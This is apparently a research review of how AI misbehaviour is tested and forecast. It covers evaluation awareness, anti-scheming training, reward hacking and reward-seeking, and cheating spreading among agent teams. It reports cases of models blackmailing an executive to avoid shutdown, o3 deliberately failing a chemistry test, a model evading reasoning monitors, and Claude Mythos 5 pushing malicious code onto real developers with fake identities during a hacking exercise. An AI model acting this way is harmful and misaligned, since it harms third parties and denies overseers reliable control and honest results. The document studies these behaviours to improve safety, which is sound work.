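Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. To make its responses more believable, this simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some live services. Another model then compared a real ending with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. When the simulator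 had none of the extra information, the other model wrongly picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases. When the simulator had all of it, that rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

The team had improved the simulator over eight rounds against a judge of this kind, so another judge might do better. They also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, and the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. That result is encouraging about the simulated environment, but replaying a model's own sessions is easier than forecasting the behaviour of a model that nobody has used yet. OpenAI has since applied the method to newer models. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement was still measured in an evaluation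 rather than in real use, though the test was more realistic than most.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Only a developer can replay its own users' private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a public substitute, WildChat, a set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to have their conversations published. Sheahan and Carroll, who both also worked on the main study, had newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations.

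Forecasts based on the old WildChat conversations were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often when tested on these conversations as it did in use, although they came from models released long before it. But for six kinds of misbehaviour related to agents' work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, so they contain little that resembles such work. An outside auditor could use them to estimate roughly how a chatbot will behave, but not how an agent will.

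### Harms too rare to sample

OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a model did something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations would have less than a one-in-ten chance of including a case. A service with a billion conversations a day would produce about a hundred cases daily. Tests that deliberately look for harmful behaviour are therefore still necessary for such rare harms, even though their scores are poor forecasts of everyday rates.

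The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found none, and Williams and colleagues concluded that no new kind occurred more often than about three times in 100,000. This conclusion assumes that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times in its sample of about 700,000 conversations. The only evidence for that assumption is that the audit detected calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour that the team already knew about.

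Both the audit and the forecasts also depend on what the grader can detect. The team used the same grader before and after release, so a consistent grading mistake would affect both results, and they would still agree. To detect several kinds of dishonesty, the grader relies on the reasoning that a model writes before answering. If future models reveal less of their reasoning, a forecast could match the later measurement even though both missed the same deception.

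Each simulation covers only the model's next reply, so it cannot show how the conversation would have continued or whether the user would have followed the advice. Early trials with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but they concerned misbehaviour that a grader can see in one reply. Detecting harm that builds up over many turns, or over days of work by an agent, requires longer observation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that pre-release tests had missed, and that improving the model on new tests based on those failures led to safer behaviour in use.

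## Do AI models behave differently because they recognise a test?

A safety test can miss a failure because the model recognises the test and behaves better while it lasts. People do something similar. Students in Klehe and Anderson's study worked harder until the experimenter left the room. This can explain a model's good results only if the model can tell a test from real use and recognising the test changes what it does. Researchers also count how often a model mentions, without being asked, that it may be in a test. That count does not measure whether recognising the test changes the model's behaviour, since a model could mention a test and carry on as usual, or behave differently without mentioning it.

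### Clues in the environment and clues in the task

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They measured the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, while people scored 0.92 in a simple comparison. Both models and people did better with agents' work than with chats. Newer models can do better, and in OpenAI's simulation study GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every conventional test.

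These scores do not show how models recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, distinguished two sources of clues. The environment may look artificial, for example because the files are too tidy. Or the task itself may seem suspicious, because few employers give an assistant a task with such a convenient chance to misbehave.

To separate the effect of the environment from that of the task, the institute built a more realistic simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company. It then took summaries of jobs its staff had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and reran them in the simulation. Because the task was the same, a model could tell a rerun from the original only by the environment. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports that three Claude models could not reliably do so. The simulation had therefore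 removed most of the clues from the environment. But the same models could still reliably distinguish the institute's safety scenarios, which gave them opportunities to sabotage research, from its staff's ordinary work.

This problem persisted with a larger set of 297 scenarios. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* found that all four of the newer Claude models it tested could pick out the test scenarios when asked. None started sabotage of its own accord. When the testers supplied a history in which sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, two other models did so 3% and 4% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did.

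It isn't clear that the models were recognising tests. The institute compared its safety scenarios with harmless everyday work, so a model could have sorted them correctly just by detecting which tasks were sensitive. A real job that offered a chance to sabotage research might also look like a test. If so, the evidence would be weakened less, because a model that behaves well whenever a task looks like a test would also behave well in the real situations that matter most. The test results would mislead only if the model could tell a staged opportunity to misbehave from a real one. Testers would need records of equally sensitive real work to check this, and such records are presumably scarce.

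### What models say without being asked

Testers look for remarks about being tested in the reasoning that models write out as they work. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, cites figures from the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 4.6. When asked directly in the UK institute's tests, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it spontaneously disclosed awareness of being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who relied only on spontaneous remarks would have concluded that awareness had fallen sharply.

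The gap between such figures does not measure hidden awareness, because asking a model whether it is in a test raises a possibility that may have played no part in its work until then. In the same way, a person may correctly identify a staged photograph only when asked about it. The lack of any remark about testing also does not prove that the model took the situation to be real, because models do not write down everything that affects their behaviour.

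Models also sometimes reason about being in a simulation when the systems and people they are dealing with are real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

System cards for the newest models suggest that this evidence is getting harder to use. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than earlier models did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model's reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to its actions, counting how often it mentions tests also becomes less informative.

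### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

A widely quoted result comes from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, by Lynch and colleagues. A model handling email for a fictional company learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested.

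The difference is very large, but it is only a correlation, because the model determined which runs fell into which group. Reasoning that began by questioning the scenario may have been more careful about everything else, including blackmail. Or the reasoning may have leaned towards blackmail first and then settled on a view of the situation that fitted. To show that recognition caused the difference, the researchers would have had to control which runs contained the belief that the scenario was a test.

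OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini against scheming (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). They taught the models a short set of principles against acting covertly, and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Taken at face value, this is a large improvement.

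But the models' reasoning often referred to being tested, and did so more often after the training. The researchers edited the reasoning in some runs so that it treated the situation either as a test or as real, then let the model continue. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning assumed a test and more common when it assumed real use. Because the researchers made the change themselves, this is evidence that the assumption affected the models' behaviour. They concluded that they could not rule out test recognition as a partial cause of the improvement. How much it contributed is unknown, and the training may also have worked in other ways.

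Editing a model's written reasoning affects only what the model has put into words. Other researchers use steering, which changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. They compare the activations produced by test-like and ordinary texts, find a pattern that distinguishes the two, and add or subtract that pattern while the model runs.

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints, which are harmless notes about the kinds of data a program uses, when it was being tested but not in ordinary use. Steering then made the model write code as it would in ordinary use, even when the text contained a clear sign of a test. The researchers had derived the steering pattern from the model as it was before this training, so the method did not depend on knowing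 what behaviour the training had added.

It is less clear whether steering works as well on a habit that nobody deliberately trained into the model. Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the model's release in 2025. When researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This is also evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour, but it is weaker than it appears. The patterns may also represent other things, such as a general sense that something is odd, and a model without that sense might misbehave more for reasons that have little to do with tests.

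Recognising a test can also lower a model's score. O'Brien describes a chemistry test, from the same collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo, in which o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers, then deliberately submitted answers that would fail. A model's response to a test therefore depends on what it infers about the test's purpose and consequences.

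### A hacking test that reached real people

A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may also behave worse, because it may conclude that nobody can get hurt. This mattered in practice in July 2026, when the UK institute gave several models a hacking exercise in which each had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

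Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the worst run. The instructions mistakenly ruled out the route the model was supposed to take. After permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 concluded that a machine in the exercise might download software from a public project, and it submitted malicious code to that project. It then used invented identities to press the project's developers, who had nothing to do with the exercise, to accept the code. A human maintainer refused, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

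Mythos 5 correctly recognised that it was in a test but mistakenly treated the maintainer as part of it. Its reasoning referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that when the institute disclosed the incident in August, it was not yet sure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. If that belief caused the attack, correcting it should prevent the attack. In October, both the institute and Anthropic published experiments that tried correcting it.

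### Replaying the attack

An agent that works for a long time produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute used these summaries to rerun the incident. They cut the record off just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. In some runs they let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns, while another program made up the responses of websites and tools. In others they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

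With about four of the added statements in the summary, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But its behaviour stayed the same, and it continued the attack in all 25 runs even when the summary included all 16 statements.

The institute then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the attack rate fell from 100% to 12% (3 of 25 runs). Järviniemi and colleagues understandably find the remaining attacks worrying, but the explicit prohibition still had a large effect, whereas telling the model 16 true facts that implied the same prohibition had none. The model apparently had the relevant information and could use it to answer a question, but did not use it to decide what to do next.

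Other models showed the same discrepancy as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack even where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. However, the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three of the models, all made by Anthropic. The other models were also continuing work that Mythos 5 had begun, rather than starting an attack themselves.

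Timing may have affected the model's behaviour in Anthropic's own replays. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started from an early point. That fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to include a remark that real people could get hurt. In replays that started midway through the attack or later, the model stopped on its own in 2% of cases, and in 5% when the record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that "momentum" builds up once an attack has begun.

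The two sets of replays agree reasonably well, since the institute's also started late, when the model had already prepared the attack. The finding that the truth about the target did not lower the attack rate therefore applies to an attack in progress. The model might not have ignored the same information at the start. However, Anthropic's early edit put a concern about harm into the model's own reasoning, while its late edit added evidence about who the developers were, so some of the contrast may come from the content of the edits rather than their timing. An experiment that made the same edit at several points would settle this.

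### Reason or excuse?

The replays suggest that the mistaken belief did not drive the attack, at least in its later stages. However, in a further experiment, the researchers also asked the model about the maintainer after each turn in the 25 runs with all 16 statements. It answered "simulated" more often as the work went on, although the evidence did not support that answer. The correction may have worn off, and the belief could then have influenced the attack again.

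Mythos 5 gave poor arguments for its belief. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, but human programmers use such assistants too. In about a third of its answers, it argued that the maintainer had to be part of the exercise because the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes what it was meant to prove. In 12%, it treated a 2026 date as a sign of an artificial world, although Anthropic released the model in June 2026.

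Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model compared, including less capable ones from the same developer. If the model were merely bad at weighing evidence, some of its errors should have favoured the opposite conclusion. The institute calls the pattern "motivated reasoning" because the model's conclusions seem to depend on what would allow it to continue the task. It suspects that training rewarded such reasoning because it helped models finish tasks, but it doesn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to check. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) notes the institute's caution that the reasoning may have caused the behaviour or merely justified a strategy already under way.

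Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs in which it continued the attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the written reasoning did not consider whether anyone real would be harmed, so the model is very unlikely to have continued because it believed the people were simulated.

The false belief sometimes came from the testers. Anthropic has described four other incidents, in exercises built by a partner, in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. A model deserves less blame for believing its instructions than for inventing its own reasons. But the consequences for anyone affected are the same, and the institute advises evaluators to count misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model says its surroundings are simulated.

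### Better behaved, or better at spotting tests?

To find out how common such attacks were in other situations, the institute also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main explanation in its reasoning.

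| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
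| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models never attempted delivery, but one of them, GPT-5.5, mostly cited practical obstacles and might do worse where an attack was easier. The high rate for Mythos 5 is hard to reconcile with its system card, in which Anthropic rated its behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Part of the difference may be due to the method, because Opus 4.8 wrote so much that it ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs. Even so, nothing in the earlier tests suggested a gap this wide. This does not necessarily mean that Mythos 5 recognised those tests, which may have contained too few situations of this kind.

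The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5. In Anthropic's replays, too, newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed, while the institute cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised an evaluation.

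The institute's doubt is based on the models' reasoning. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The newer Claude models scored much higher on both measures. Behaviour and test recognition both improved from one model to the next, so comparing models cannot show whether they behaved better because they recognised the test. Like Anthropic's blackmail result, this is a correlation, but it leaves even more room for other explanations because successive models differ in many ways.

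With GPT-6 Astra, the test may instead have overstated the danger. The model correctly stated in its reasoning in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it still attempted delivery in about a third. It might have been more careful on the real internet. A test can therefore overstate the danger when a model suspects that its surroundings are fake, and understate it when the model suspects that its own conduct is being tested. A single figure for "evaluation awareness" that combines the two suspicions would be of little use for correcting a test result.

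The experiments with edited reasoning and with steering suggest a way to test why the newer Claude models behave better. Researchers could suppress Opus 5.5's recognition of alignment tests and run the same 100 exercises again. If it still attempted no attacks, the case that better training explains the improvement would be much stronger. If attacks reappeared, test recognition would explain some of the improvement, though researchers would first have to check that the suppression had not made the model more reckless in general.

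## Does safety training carry over to new tasks and to teams of agents?

Even a model that never detects that it is being tested can behave worse in use than in training, because its safety training may not have covered its new tasks. Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will encounter, so they rely on good behaviour carrying over from the training tasks to other tasks, and increasingly from a single agent to a team.

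### Trained in chat, working as an agent

For years safety training consisted mostly of conversations. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (2024), Kumar and colleagues found that models that refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out when controlling a web browser.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2025) found a similar split. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded, for example by making a test program exit before it can report a failure. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks and then trained it on real coding tasks that it could cheat on. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to help build a tool for detecting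 reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks. Preventing the cheating avoided the problem, and more varied safety training reduced it. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks cut the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model kept cheating. Presumably, cheating with permission did not teach the model that it was the kind of system that breaks rules. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) regard giving this permission as a partial remedy, since later work found that it can still have undesirable effects elsewhere.

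The researchers had deliberately taught that model how to cheat, but Anthropic's ordinary models had a similar gap. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined why Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail in the company's earlier experiment. They considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether it had spilled over from training in other skills, or whether safety training had left a gap, and they came to favour the last explanation. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of chats without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. One clue was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a fictional scenario when the AI in it was not named Claude.

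They also found that misbehaviour fell as reinforcement learning (training by trial and grading) continued, and took this as evidence against the other two explanations. The decline is weak evidence against a spillover from other skills, because this part of the experiment trained the model only on tasks meant to make it harmless.

Kutasov and colleagues helped close the gap by adding descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions to the chats, while leaving the users' requests unchanged. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in agent tests improved somewhat faster than with plain chats, perhaps because it stopped associating the rules with the absence of tools.

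### Good examples or good reasons

To stop the blackmail, Kutasov and colleagues took the obvious approach of training on scenarios like the test. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, and kept only the answers in which it behaved well. They then used three tests to see whether the trained model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sizes below are in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

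| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Size | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in test-like scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with fuller ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The first result is surprisingly poor, given that every example showed the model resisting a temptation very like the ones in the test. Many of those answers ignored the opportunity to misbehave. To get better answers, the researchers gave the model instructions such as to be honest or to respect established rules, then removed the instructions before training on what it wrote. In one of the new answers, the AI faces an unfair comparison with a rival system, explains that altering the data would be falsification, and decides to object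 openly.

The advice in the last row was very different from the test. A user described a difficult situation, such as a copyright dispute, and the model discussed what to do, with no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Training on these conversations still worked as well as training on 28 times as much material modelled on the test, and it led to better results on a broader automated assessment of the model's behaviour.

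That broader assessment matters more than the 1%, because training on test-like scenarios reduced misbehaviour in the test but transferred little to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on such scenarios before release, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic used the newer methods instead.

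Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their results support this but do not separate the effect of the reasons from that of the answers' general quality. In the last step of preparing the advice, a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Training on the advice without this rewriting left misbehaviour at 19%, barely lower than with no further training. The rewriting could have improved the explanations, the conclusions or both.

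There is still a plausible reason why explanations would help. Researchers at Anthropic who work on a related method argue that a model can draw different lessons from the same examples. A model that repeatedly declines to blackmail an executive might learn not to coerce people, not to use private emails, or to be careful when somebody mentions shutting it down. All three lessons fit the examples, but they lead to different behaviour when the model finds a password. The researchers propose training the model first on documents that explain what its developer wants and why, and only then on examples.

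Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. In a separate experiment, blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories involved blackmail, and the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. Both models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have known it, though they may have recognised it as a test. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

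### Learning what the grader wants

A model trained to be honest may learn to value honesty, or it may learn that graders reward it. The two models behave identically as long as graders reward honesty, but they behave differently when the grader is absent or rewards something else.

The second tendency, which Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI call reward-seeking, is how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To measure it, they changed that belief by training the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts describing what the grader and some other authority wanted. The documents never showed an AI acting on this information, so the model could not copy the behaviour from them. The researchers did not put the grader's wishes in the instructions because a capable model might disbelieve them or take them for a test.

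The method needs two copies of the model. One reads that the grader wants A and the developer wants B, and the other reads the reverse. The researchers then compare how often each copy does A:

gap = rate of A when the grader wants A − rate of A when the developer wants A

A positive gap means the model sides with its grader. Naming a second authority was necessary because, in early trials, a model that read about only one authority tended to act as if the others agreed with that authority.

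In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, and then cannot finish its coding task without that tool. Højmark and colleagues tried this on an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. The earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had read that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if it had read that the grader rewarded honesty. The later version did so 87% and 9% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

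The later version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any of the documents, so the belief that finishing is rewarded did not make it less honest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty made it far more honest, even though it had also read that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. A developer who saw only the 9% figure would think the training had worked.

Further tests used choices of coding style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's average influence grew over the training run, whether it conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When two of those authorities conflicted, their relative influence changed much less, which makes it less likely that later versions of the model were just better at absorbing documents. The growth was uneven, and on some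 kinds of task it was uncertain.

Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one question of style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original model and 86 for the cheating one. The documents never mentioned the tricks the cheating model used, which suggests it had learned something broader than those tricks. With a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

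This evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model, and mostly from short programming tasks, though the gap also widened in a test that gave the model a reason to falsify regulatory reports. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported that the effect did not appear when the experiment was tried on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo may have had too little training to produce the effect, or the wrong kind. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training a good deal before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. Reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but nobody yet knows how often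 it does.

### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can make a habit more common without rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to this process. The part that describes selection is:

change in average trait = Cov(w, s) / average w

Here s measures how strongly an attempt shows the trait, w is the weight that training gives the attempt, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if attempts with more of the trait tend to get more weight. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts include reasoning about its grader. If those attempts succeed 60% of the time, the others succeed 50% of the time, and training weights attempts by their success, the share of attempts with such reasoning rises to 11.8% after one round. It would reach 41% after ten rounds if both success rates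 stayed the same.

The paper's simplest experiment is a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The reward depended only on a hidden measure of quality, yet a trait that correlated positively with quality became more common, and one that correlated negatively became rarer.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on 3 December, van der Weij and colleagues set out a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more variety favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. For example, if training consists of 100,000 attempts at a single kind of task, a habit that suits that task is reinforced throughout. If the attempts are spread over a thousand kinds of task, each specialised habit gets only about a hundred attempts, while working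 out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. In a mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided training is varied enough.

This seems to contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who found that variety made safety training carry over better, but both findings can be right. Varied training reinforces whatever works in every setting, and that includes honesty if every grader rewards it. A model could therefore improve on unfamiliar tests either because it learned to be honest or because it learned to do what graders reward. Anthropic's most successful training material was written advice for the model to imitate, which gave it less opportunity to learn about graders, though this is an inference that has yet to be tested. Researchers could settle the question by giving the advice-trained model documents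 in which the grader rewards blackmail and checking whether it still refuses.

### One accepted cheat

The people around a trainee also affect what he does with his training, and AI agents increasingly work alongside other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how far one agent's cheating spreads to others. Most of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

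Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. Agents had instructions not to write code to suit particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted if it had passed the tests and rejected if it had failed. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

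That contrast probably overstates the effect of the teammate. Whether the record contained a cheat depended on what the team had done with the same problem, and some problems may be easier to cheat on. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated, and Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases.

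Vaid made a better comparison in an experiment where he controlled the record each agent saw. Luna cheated in 44% of cases when the record showed no cheating and in 96% when it showed a single accepted cheat. Two other OpenAI models reacted in the same way: a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. These effects are still very large, and controlling the record let Vaid show what caused the behaviour, which Fleishman could not do with his foremen.

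It is less clear that the influence was social. Every agent copied a cheat presented as a teammate's work, but 72 of 84 also copied it when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. The agents could see from the record that the method worked, and the word "accepted" suggested that they were allowed to use it. Vaid's experiments with the label support the point about permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

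Honest teammates could reduce cheating, but mainly if they spoke up early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. Three rounds after cheating first appeared among the other agents, the cheating rate had risen from 11% to 30%. It stayed at 12% where planted honest agents posted warnings.

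Cheating carried over to new problems in some settings. In a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The models' weights never changed, so the habit lasted only as long as something in the agent's context sustained it.

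Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so a model's own training can keep it from copying a bad example. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and he cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All his tasks were also programming problems with a single faulty test, so his results don't show how readily agents would copy, for example, a teammate's false report to a customer.

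### Nobody's job

A team of agents can behave badly without a bad example to follow. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. In one task, each had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating just the 27 needed to reach the 95% target would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient across all 100.

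Teams let more sepsis cases go undetected to save money than the single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of the single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

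Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Each programmer in a team was responsible for one module. Teams were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data, and so discover that it missed patients. Agents in teams that did notice were more likely to explain the problem away or treat it as another agent's business. Once the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4.

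That adjustment does not prove that the checking made the difference, since a team inclined to caution might both check more and treat more patients. The researchers' attempts to change the team are better evidence. Giving one programmer responsibility for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change anyone's code, helped with most models. It worked most reliably when the manager also wrote a document at the start setting out what a safe program had to do. Telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably work, apparently because each could still leave it to the others. Having them review each other's code did not reliably work either.

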